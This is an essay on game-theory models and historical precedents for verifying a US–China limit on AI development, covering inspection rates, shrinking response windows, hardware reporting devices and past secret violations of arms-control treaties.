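| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. Knowing a rival's capability in addition to one's own usually increases the danger, but reduces it when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the last row.

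Inspectors who count a rival's chips and test its AI systems would supply this kind of knowledge. However, the teams in this model cannot agree to stop, and one of them always builds the AI. The result is therefore a warning about transparency when there is no limit on AI development.

### Far apart or neck and neck

These averages combine two opposite effects, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) separates. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, and harder if they find they are close.

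In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and e = 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.8, so it accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.4, it chooses complete safety. If it learns instead that the figure is 1.4, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster if it wins to 80%.

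Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance adds more to the chance of winning. The United States and China are badly placed both because they are close, with Chinese models perhaps four to nine months behind, and because many people in both countries expect the race to be decisive. Better information about that gap would probably make each side less careful unless it came with a limit. But each government already knows roughly where the other stands from published models, so inspections might not change their behaviour much.

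A follower's behavior depends on its hostility as well as its position. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, while a capable and very hostile follower gambles by using it early.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each side would lose by ending the exchange. When the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A follower close behind may prefer its chance of winning to anything the leader would share, and a leader far ahead may see little reason to share with a rival that poses no threat. For the United States and China, the gap is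 more likely to be too small than too large.

### Whether it pays to race alone

Katzke and Futerman base their stag hunt on three dangers of racing alone: war, loss of control and concentrated power at home. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman derive all three dangers from these beliefs. On those assumptions, the United States could avoid a pre-emptive attack only if China had not realised what superintelligence could do, did not know how far the American project had got, or expected to win the race itself.

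The same belief also makes the state more likely to lose control of its system. To dominate every other country, including those with advanced AI of their own, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it.

Katzke and Futerman's model differs from a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that racing while the rival holds back is worth less to a state than joint restraint. The possibility of racing in secret weakens part of the case for this assumption. A rival that does not know about a project has no reason to attack it, so the danger of war depends on the chance of discovery. Katzke and Futerman reply that nobody could hide a project of that size. The concentration of power may not deter a government either, since the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves. That leaves loss of control as the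 strongest reason for a state not to race alone, but governments and experts disagree about this reason more than the others.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the developer that skips precautions bears the risk. That may describe a faulty commercial product, but an uncontrolled superintelligence built by a reckless state would also endanger rivals that kept the agreement.

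### A game with inspections

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes a prisoner's dilemma and asks what inspections could achieve in it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, designed the model to test proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause frontier development together from 2035 to 2040.

Each of the two countries in the model either pauses or advances. Y is the value a country places on surviving, and Z is the extra value it places on strategic control, the ability to determine how events turn out. A country has a share χ of that control if both pause or both advance, and all of it if it advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. A country loses c by advancing and d by pausing. In Gan's baseline, Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 0.5, p₀ = 10%,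 p₁ = 20%, p₂ = 40%, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It races while its rival waits (T) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival races (S) | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Since T > C > R > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Without inspections both countries race and get 1.0.

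To escape, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the monthly rate at which inspectors discover an ongoing violation. If the follower accepts, each country gives up 27m in advance and then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors discover a violation within the response window, w, the honest country can restart its programme, and both get R. If they discover it later or not at all, the cheat gets T and its victim gets S.

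The agreement has to pass two tests. One is deterrence. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a cheat can expect 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32%. Above that level, cheating does not pay. Because discoveries arrive at random, the chance of making one within w months is 1 − exp(−mw), and the general condition is

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

With the baseline values, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation.

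The other test is whether both countries would join. Neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so 27m cannot exceed C − R, which is 1.5. Lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of that gain and saved development costs for the other 0.6. The highest acceptable m is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, the agreement passes both tests, and each country is left with about 1.64 after paying for the minimum monitoring.

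A 32% chance of timely discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. This deters only a rival whose payoffs are close to the assumed ones. A government unsure of its rival's motives might want to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10%. With a 12-month window, that would require an m of 0.19 and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for catches only 49% of violations in time. At the baseline values, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% before both would pay for the 10% limit.

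Deterrence also requires the honest country to carry out its threat to race. It does so here because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Even a well-monitored agreement can fail if each country expects the other to cheat, because joint racing remains an equilibrium.

### The shrinking response window

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

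Suppose the gap is 30 units, and the follower at first closes 1 unit a month through its own research and 4 through diffusion. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But if diffusion always closes the same share of the remaining gap, it contributes only 2 units a month once the gap has halved, and catching up takes about 12 months. Gan adjusts the full model to match a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, both taken from the AI Futures Project. These values imply that diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

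If the follower cheats, the leader has those 12 months to respond. The time to respond shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, even though neither side's best model improves. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum m | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
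|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A country's payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 it would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The two tests can no longer both be met once the window falls to 0.383/0.056 = 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

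That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. If both countries do the same amount of it and inspectors can verify this, the agreement holds until month 25.5.

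A cheater needs less time to catch up when the rivals are closely matched. A follower six months behind with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are equally capable, either could pass the other's frozen frontier immediately, so Gan asks how large a secret lead would have to be to decide the contest. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline price. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4. The main example resembles the United States and China as they are now, with one side ahead in both models and chips. If China closed the gap in chips, an agreement would become harder to maintain even if its models stayed as far behind.

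### How much a government wants control

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of Y or Z, and the paper keeps Z at 4. Yet the value of control determines what kind of game the two countries play. The figures below, which are not Gan's own, come from putting other values of Z into the paper's formulas and leaving the rest of the baseline unchanged.

| Z | C | T | R | S | Best choice without monitoring | Timely discovery needed | Agreement holds until |
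|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Pause | None | No monitoring needed |
| 2.4 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.60 | The opposite of the rival's choice | Threat not credible | Monitoring cannot deter |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Race | 21% | About month 30 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Race | 32% | Month 18.9 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 6.40 | 2.20 | 0.60 | Race | 50% | About month 11 |
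| 20 | 9.70 | 16.00 | 5.80 | 0.60 | Race | 62% | About month 20 |

Cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement is worth 0.8Z, and keeping the agreement is worth 0.7 + 0.45Z, so cheating is the better choice only if Z is above 2. At that point, control is worth more than twice as much as everything else a country values about surviving. If Z is below 2, each country should pause regardless of what the other does.

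The full prisoner's dilemma appears only when Z is above about 2.67. Between 2 and 2.67 the countries are playing chicken, a game in which each wants to press ahead but would rather give way than have both press ahead. In that range, a country that caught its rival cheating would keep waiting, because joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. The rival would know this, so inspections could not deter it from cheating.

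When Z, the desire for control, is above 2.67, raising it always increases the chance of discovering cheating that an agreement requires, but doesn't always shorten the agreement. At Z = 20, each country has so much at stake that it will pay for far more monitoring than at Z = 8. This result depends on the price of monitoring staying at 27 while everything else grows, so it may not apply well to real governments.

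The risk when one country races alone matters as much as the value of control. If Z is back at 4 but that risk of catastrophe is above 34% instead of 20%, the value of cheating falls below 2.5, and the game becomes the stag hunt that Katzke and Futerman describe. Gan's model and theirs are therefore only about 14 percentage points of risk apart, and nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence that precisely. Two well-informed governments could easily make estimates on opposite sides of 34%.

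However, a greater danger does not always make cooperation easier. Gan also runs the game with risks taken from the takeoff scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to race would not be credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk would be low enough for the leader to race in response, and the agreement would hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the beginning, but pausing is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

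### What Gan's results depend on

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they should not be read as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The argument that the response window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates because it depends only on a growing stock of chips and a frozen frontier.

An important assumption is that a follower wins the contest once it passes the level at which the leader paused. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore has an incentive to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which again raises the question of how long an AI lead would last.

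The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that everyone believes what they find, and that a country that has started to cheat cannot stop and hide the evidence. Real monitoring would be less reliable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, includes one complication by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. A similar delay before inspectors noticed a violation would use up part of the response window.

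Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If inspections also caused each country a loss of 0.5 from exposed secrets, only 1.0 would remain to pay for monitoring, and the agreement would fail before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If that loss were above about 0.64, the agreement could not begin.

The benefits of a pause are uncertain too. Gan assumes that the first country to finish its AI programme also ends the danger from the other's, for example by stopping it. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the other country's programme instead continues until it finishes, the chance is 79%.

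The paper shows no sign of peer review. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of it. The formulas for deterrence and participation are simple enough to verify by hand, but the simulated catch-up times are harder to check.

### Why being able to restart quickly helps

Deterrence in Gan's model depends on how soon the honest country can respond. The agreement holds until month 18.9 if that country can restart immediately, until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two.

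In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that an agreement that only verifies compliance can be more stable than one that physically prevents violations. They study a proposed device that would sit alongside an AI chip and either report what the chip computes or block forbidden computations. If the devices only report, an honest country that learns of cheating can immediately use its own chips for the forbidden computations too, so the cheater gains only a short head start. If the devices block computations, a country that secretly found a way around them could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

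Their model gives a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe, and U to winning. If an unrestricted race has a probability D of ending in catastrophe, and the first country to cheat would otherwise win with probability P, the agreement is stable when

U × (1 − D) × P < 1

If U is 1.5 and D is 10%, cheating benefits only a country that expects to win at least 74% of the time. Quick discovery should keep P close to 50%, which leaves some margin for error. But if U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a head start of even a few weeks might raise P above that. Aarne and Petrie also state that no head start would make cheating worthwhile if D is above 1/U. Their formula actually gives 1 − 1/U, which for U = 1.5 means a 33% chance of catastrophe instead of 67%, so this part of their case is stronger than they claim.

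The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. They also concede that it makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.4, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74% to about 65%. A country already far ahead may also have little reason to sign. With an 80% chance of winning, U at 1.5 and D at 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement. The follower could offer concessions to make up the difference.

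Quick resumption would not help if a violator could do decisive damage before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie think that if verification were almost continuous, the violator would have to do that damage within hours, which they consider implausible at present. They worry more about an agreement collapsing, because both countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately begin a race more dangerous than the one they had stopped. The threat of that race might discourage cheating, but it would also make any mistaken accusation far more dangerous.

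The response window in Gan's model shrinks because the number of chips keeps growing. The two countries could keep their existing data centres running under inspection and agree not to add to them. The window would then stay at 12 months, as long as neither side found better ways to use the chips it already had.

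## Arms treaties that were secretly broken

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a violation in time always responds, but real governments have sometimes known about a violation for years and done very little. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned of this in *After Detection—What?* (1961). The best-known cases of secret cheating include some that the other side never discovered and others that it discovered but failed to act on.

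### Why detection may not deter

Iklé was writing about the proposed ban on nuclear tests, which had set off a long debate about how to detect a secret explosion. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé thought the debate neglected how other states would respond to a violation once they detected it. Even if inspectors were almost certain to catch a violation, a state would still cheat if it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

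Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences for a state caught cheating: world opinion may turn against it, the injured country may respond politically, that country may take the military steps it would have taken without an agreement, or it may go further. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because the public soon forgets. He also doubted that restoring the earlier military balance was enough. A cheat could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it would gain if nobody noticed and be no worse off if somebody did. Deterring it would take a punishment, and to impose one the injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous arms race.

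The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows both parts of the argument. In it, a state loses by cheating if the chance that the other side discovers the violation and responds is above one in three. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but their government acts on only 30% of the reports, that chance is 27%, and the state still gains by cheating. The "heads you lose" problem arises with a state that sees no value in joint restraint, so that restraint is worth 1 to it, the same as an open race. If the only response to cheating is to resume the race, the state gets 1 when caught and 4 when not, so it will cheat however good the inspectors are. If a punishment would leave it with −2 instead, it stops cheating once the chance of being caught and punished is above one half.

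### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers and abolished conscription and the General Staff. It also banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the Allies undermined this right by requiring Germany to set up a liaison committee, which the German army staffed. The committee's first head was a general who strongly opposed the treaty. Liaison officers often blocked or delayed visits, citing safety, and for most of 1923 Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors because their countries had occupied the Ruhr.

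The German General Staff continued under the name of the Troops Office. Demobilised soldiers joined paramilitary groups that stayed close to the army, and the police remained larger than the treaty allowed. The Allies had insisted on long service to stop Germany from passing large numbers of young men through the army, but this produced a small, highly trained force that could later lead a much larger one. German pilots also trained at Lipetsk from the mid-1920s until 1933, and tank crews trained near Kazan. Both sites were in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

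Little of this stayed hidden for long. Inspectors reported many violations in the early 1920s, and in December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* described the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. After the article appeared, the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors. The politician Philipp Scheidemann then raised the dealings in the Reichstag, and the government fell. The inspectors left at the end of January 1927. Koch and colleagues note that several disputes about compliance were still open. The League of Nations took over investigating them but did nothing.

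Hitler expanded the secret programmes and then made them public. In March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned this in April. In June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of the Royal Navy, including submarines, which Versailles had banned.

Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together they laid the foundations for rearmament. The Allies still had time to stop Germany in 1935. They had seen that threats could work, since a threat to occupy the Ruhr had reportedly persuaded Germany to reduce its army to 100,000 men, but by the 1930s they no longer wanted to use force.

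In the 1920s Germany preserved mostly people and plans, which inspectors could not count. An AI limit would have the same gap. A state that shut down its largest data centres would keep the engineers who knew how to use them, and it might rent computers in a third country, as Germany borrowed airfields from the Soviet Union. The political conditions would differ, however, because the United States and China would negotiate a limit that bound both, whereas the victors imposed Versailles on one country, most of whose people considered it illegitimate. Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to break agreements forced on them.

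### False tonnages between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. Governments reported the size of new ships to one another, but nobody had the right to measure them. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard staff found it was well over the limit. Germany accepted the battleship limit in its agreements with Britain in the 1930s and declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons. The ship actually displaced about 41,700 tons, 19% more, and British naval intelligence largely believed the declaration until the war.

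Judging by the *Bismarck*, the Admiralty was probably too optimistic in expecting to notice any large excess in tonnage. By lying about the ship's tonnage, Germany gained one stronger battleship, but the British still knew that the ship existed and roughly when it would be ready.

An excess of 19% would also matter little under a compute threshold. It would put the violator less than a month ahead, on the earlier estimate that each doubling of computing power gives a little over three months of progress. But a false declaration about computation could be far larger. A shipyard cannot pass off a 350,000-ton ship as a 35,000-ton one because anyone can see the hull, whereas a developer could understate the computation in a run tenfold without changing how the data centre looks.

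### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found it plausible.

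In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin called "Yellow Rain" in South-East Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that the administration failed to convince many friendly governments, which concluded that they could not trust American evidence. Iklé had argued that the public must see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial, and a rival's intelligence service would have difficulty providing such evidence.

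Two of the people who ran the programme provided proof of its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and according to Brookings (2016), Russia admitted to the clandestine programme and agreed to eliminate it. In 1994, American and Russian scientists led by Matthew Meselson published independent evidence in *Science* showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

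London and Washington had pressed Moscow in private after Pasechnik's defection, partly to avoid damaging Gorbachev. They then set up a joint process with Russia that included visits to each other's laboratories. Russia never opened its main military biological sites, and in 2001 Roberts still described doubts about its compliance. He also points out that the United States could not make the usual military reply of building the same weapons. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little value in them, and it was not going to rebuild them because Russia had cheated.

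Biopreparat could pass off its weapons work as civilian because fermenters and freeze-dryers are used to make both vaccines and biological weapons. Chips also have both civilian and military uses, so an AI agreement that relied on promises alone would repeat the convention's weakness. The Soviet case shows that a government may sign such a promise without intending to keep it. Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder for the other side to tolerate. The West could live with years of uncertainty about biological weapons because it already had a nuclear deterrent and did not want such weapons. A secretly trained model might help with everything from weapons research to building the next model, and the honest state would want the same abilities.

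### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. In practice the inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. During the 1980s Iraq built a programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter and partly at sites they did not know about. At Tarmiya it installed calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and most foreign experts considered obsolete.

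Inspectors visited Iraq about every six months and found the declared nuclear material in place, including in November 1990. But after invading Kuwait that August, Iraq had begun a plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months, taking advantage of the gap between visits. Coalition bombing interrupted the work in January 1991.

Foreign intelligence did little better than the inspectors. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began. Inspectors later found more than 20. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme and how close it had come to a weapon.

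Iraq's defeat exposed the programme. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider powers, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, but the plan to use the reactor fuel came out only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The inspectors destroyed or removed what they found. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to its inspection agreements that lets it visit more sites and take environmental samples to look for undeclared work.

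Iraq is the closest precedent for an AI treaty built on a register of chips. Inspectors could account for every registered chip and still know nothing about a secret cluster elsewhere. A state could also misuse its declared data centres between inspections, as Iraq planned to do with its reactor fuel. Weekly inspections would have ruined that plan, and AI inspections would need to be at least as frequent to catch a twelve-day training run. The way the case ended is no guide, however. Inspectors could search Iraq so thoroughly because its army had just lost a war, and nobody will have that kind of power over the United States or China.

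### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them in three years. Koch and colleagues explain that the treaty had no end date, but its inspections were due to continue for only ten years after those three. The inspections ended in 2001, and nothing replaced them.

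Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had hidden the missile's purpose. The treaty allowed flights beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond that distance from a fixed launcher, then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

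American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia Matters notes that the State Department repeated the finding in its reports for each of the next three years. Meanwhile, Russia deployed the missile, and by early 2019 American officials counted four battalions armed with it.

Russia denied breaking the treaty. It complained that the United States would not identify the missile, and when American officials named the 9M729 in 2017, it said that the missile complied. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, saying correctly that displaying a canister could not prove the missile's range. The United States kept most of its evidence secret, so outsiders could not check it, although all the NATO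 allies endorsed the American conclusion in December 2018.

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It objected to armed drones and to the target missiles used in tests of American missile defences, but its most serious complaint was about a missile-defence base in Romania, whose launchers resembled those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that it had not equipped the base to launch Tomahawks. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's concern seem more plausible, but it did not show that the Romanian base had broken the treaty, nor did it excuse the 9M729.

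The United States responded over six years, first with diplomatic meetings and sanctions on the companies involved, then with research on a similar missile, and finally by withdrawing from the treaty. Russia kept its missile and no longer had to hide it. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, suggests that Russia may have cheated because the balance of forces had shifted against it since 1987. He argues that cheating, though illegitimate, can be a sign that an agreement needs adjusting. If he is right, an AI limit that was fair at first could later tempt one side to cheat, as the two sides' chips and training methods improved at different rates.

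An AI developer could do the equivalent of the two-part test by dividing a large training run into stages that each fall below the threshold. A treaty would therefore have to count all the computation used to produce a model, and it would need inspections for as long as the limit applied.

### A failure of detection or of response?

Iklé's distinction divides the cases fairly evenly:

| Case | When other governments had good evidence | What they did | Main failure |
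|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Early 1920s | Protested, withdrew inspectors, later accepted it | Response |
| *Bismarck*'s tonnage | During the war | Nothing before the war | Detection |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspicion from 1979, an insider's account in 1989 | Applied private pressure, then arranged joint visits | Both |
| Iraq before 1991 | After its defeat | Dismantled the programme | Detection |
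| 9M729 missile | By 2013 | Protested for years, then withdrew | Response |

He was right that detection alone does not deter, but even very good plans for a response would have been useless in Iraq before 1991, because nobody knew about the violations. Better inspection would have helped most in Iraq and much less in Germany, where inspectors had already reported many of the violations.

Koch and colleagues give most weight to how much each side cares. Germany in the 1920s wanted to regain its strength, while Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles. They also find that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce. Their one example of successful enforcement involves a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and kept demanding its removal until the Soviet Union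 admitted the violation and agreed to remove it in 1989. Koch and colleagues doubt that America's allies would have persisted for so long, since many of them did not think the radar was important. Roberts similarly observes that members of larger treaties rarely act against cheating that does not threaten them.

This favours an AI limit centred on the United States and China, because each would see the other's cheating as a direct threat and neither would need a coalition to respond. The stakes would also be more even than they were in Weimar Germany. But the Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years to settle, even though the violation was easy to detect, and the change of leadership in Moscow helped. The negotiators of the 1972 treaty had considered such a violation unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government expected to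 be caught and thought it could live with the American reaction.

They advise governments to decide before signing which violations are most likely and how they will respond to each. For AI, the simplest response would be an automatic right to resume training, so that an honest state would not have to persuade anyone first. Aarne and Petrie's reporting devices would let it resume quickly. This right is what Iklé called a restorative measure, so it would deter a government that preferred joint restraint to a race. Deterring a government that joined only to slow its rival would require a further penalty, such as losing access to foreign chips, and the state that cut off access would have to accept the resulting losses.

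Resuming training is also a less complete remedy than removing a radar. The Soviet Union could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in view of American satellites, but a state caught with an illegal model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. The honest state could be sure of restoring the earlier balance only by catching up, and it would have months to do so, whereas the victims in these cases had years.

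### The case against arms control

Some critics think this record should discourage governments from negotiating at all. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that agreements meant to produce stability cannot work if the other side does not want it, and that China and Russia want to replace the international order the United States wants to preserve. He draws on the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is easiest between countries that do not need it. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain, for example, but has no reason to want any.

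Trachtenberg thinks treaties are harmful as well as ineffective, because the democratic side obeys them and relaxes. He says American officials expected the 1972 limits on missile defence to remove the Soviet Union's reason for building more offensive missiles, but the Soviet Union then carried out its greatest build-up of large missiles able to strike American forces and later cheated on several agreements. He would keep talking to Moscow and Beijing but does not expect negotiations to achieve anything useful, and he wants the United States to modernise its nuclear forces without delay.

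Other writers at his institution, the National Institute for Public Policy, share this view. Schneider (2026), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, calls the Soviet and Russian record on compliance very bad, and Dodge (2025) says arms control has influenced American security policy "for worse rather than better". Koch and colleagues, whose study the institute also published, are more willing to make exceptions, and say the INF Treaty was clearly in America's interest when Reagan signed it. They also anticipate the objection that studying only broken agreements skews their sample, and reply that agreements nobody violated are rare.

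The usual reply is that the other side often found the violations before they changed the balance of power. This is true of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union never finished. It is probably also true of the 9M729 cruise missile, since a few battalions did not alter the nuclear balance between Russia and the United States. The INF Treaty, by contrast, had removed 2,692 missiles. Perkovich adds that American and Soviet stockpiles of about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads have fallen to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. Arms control was not the only reason, but those cuts would be hard to explain if the treaties had just given Moscow cover to arm. He also notes that the United States has damaged agreements by leaving the missile-defence treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying.

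Trachtenberg's example of the missile-defence treaty is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union was already developing some of its largest new missiles before it signed. The build-up shows that the treaty failed to stop these missiles, but not that it caused them. His broader argument about conflicting aims is harder to answer. If Beijing wants above all to overtake the United States, it has little reason to accept a limit that preserves an American lead, and it may treat any agreement as a way to gain time. But a government can want to overthrow the existing order and still fear an AI that nobody controls. The argument therefore fully applies only if Chinese leaders think the danger from AI is small.

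Iraq shows a weakness in the reply to the sceptics. Its programme came close to success undetected, and it failed because Saddam Hussein provoked an unrelated war by invading Kuwait. Other violations took years to matter. Germany needed several years to turn its hidden cadres into an army, and Russia spent most of a decade on the 9M729, so the other side could notice late, respond slowly and still be in time. A rival that discovered a secret training run that late would probably face a system several generations ahead of its own.

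## Secret violations of whaling and ozone agreements, and what the record shows

Environmental agreements, like arms treaties, require each state to give up something profitable and trust the others to do the same. Two secret violations of such agreements are unusually well documented. From 1948 the Soviet Union hid the killing of almost 180,000 whales, and outsiders learned the scale only after the country collapsed. From about 2013, companies in eastern China released large amounts of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and scientists detected the increase in the air within about five years.

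### Soviet whaling

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Under it, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) limited the catch, fixed hunting seasons and areas, protected some species and set minimum lengths for others. Each country reported its own catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, compare the Soviet reports with the true figures:

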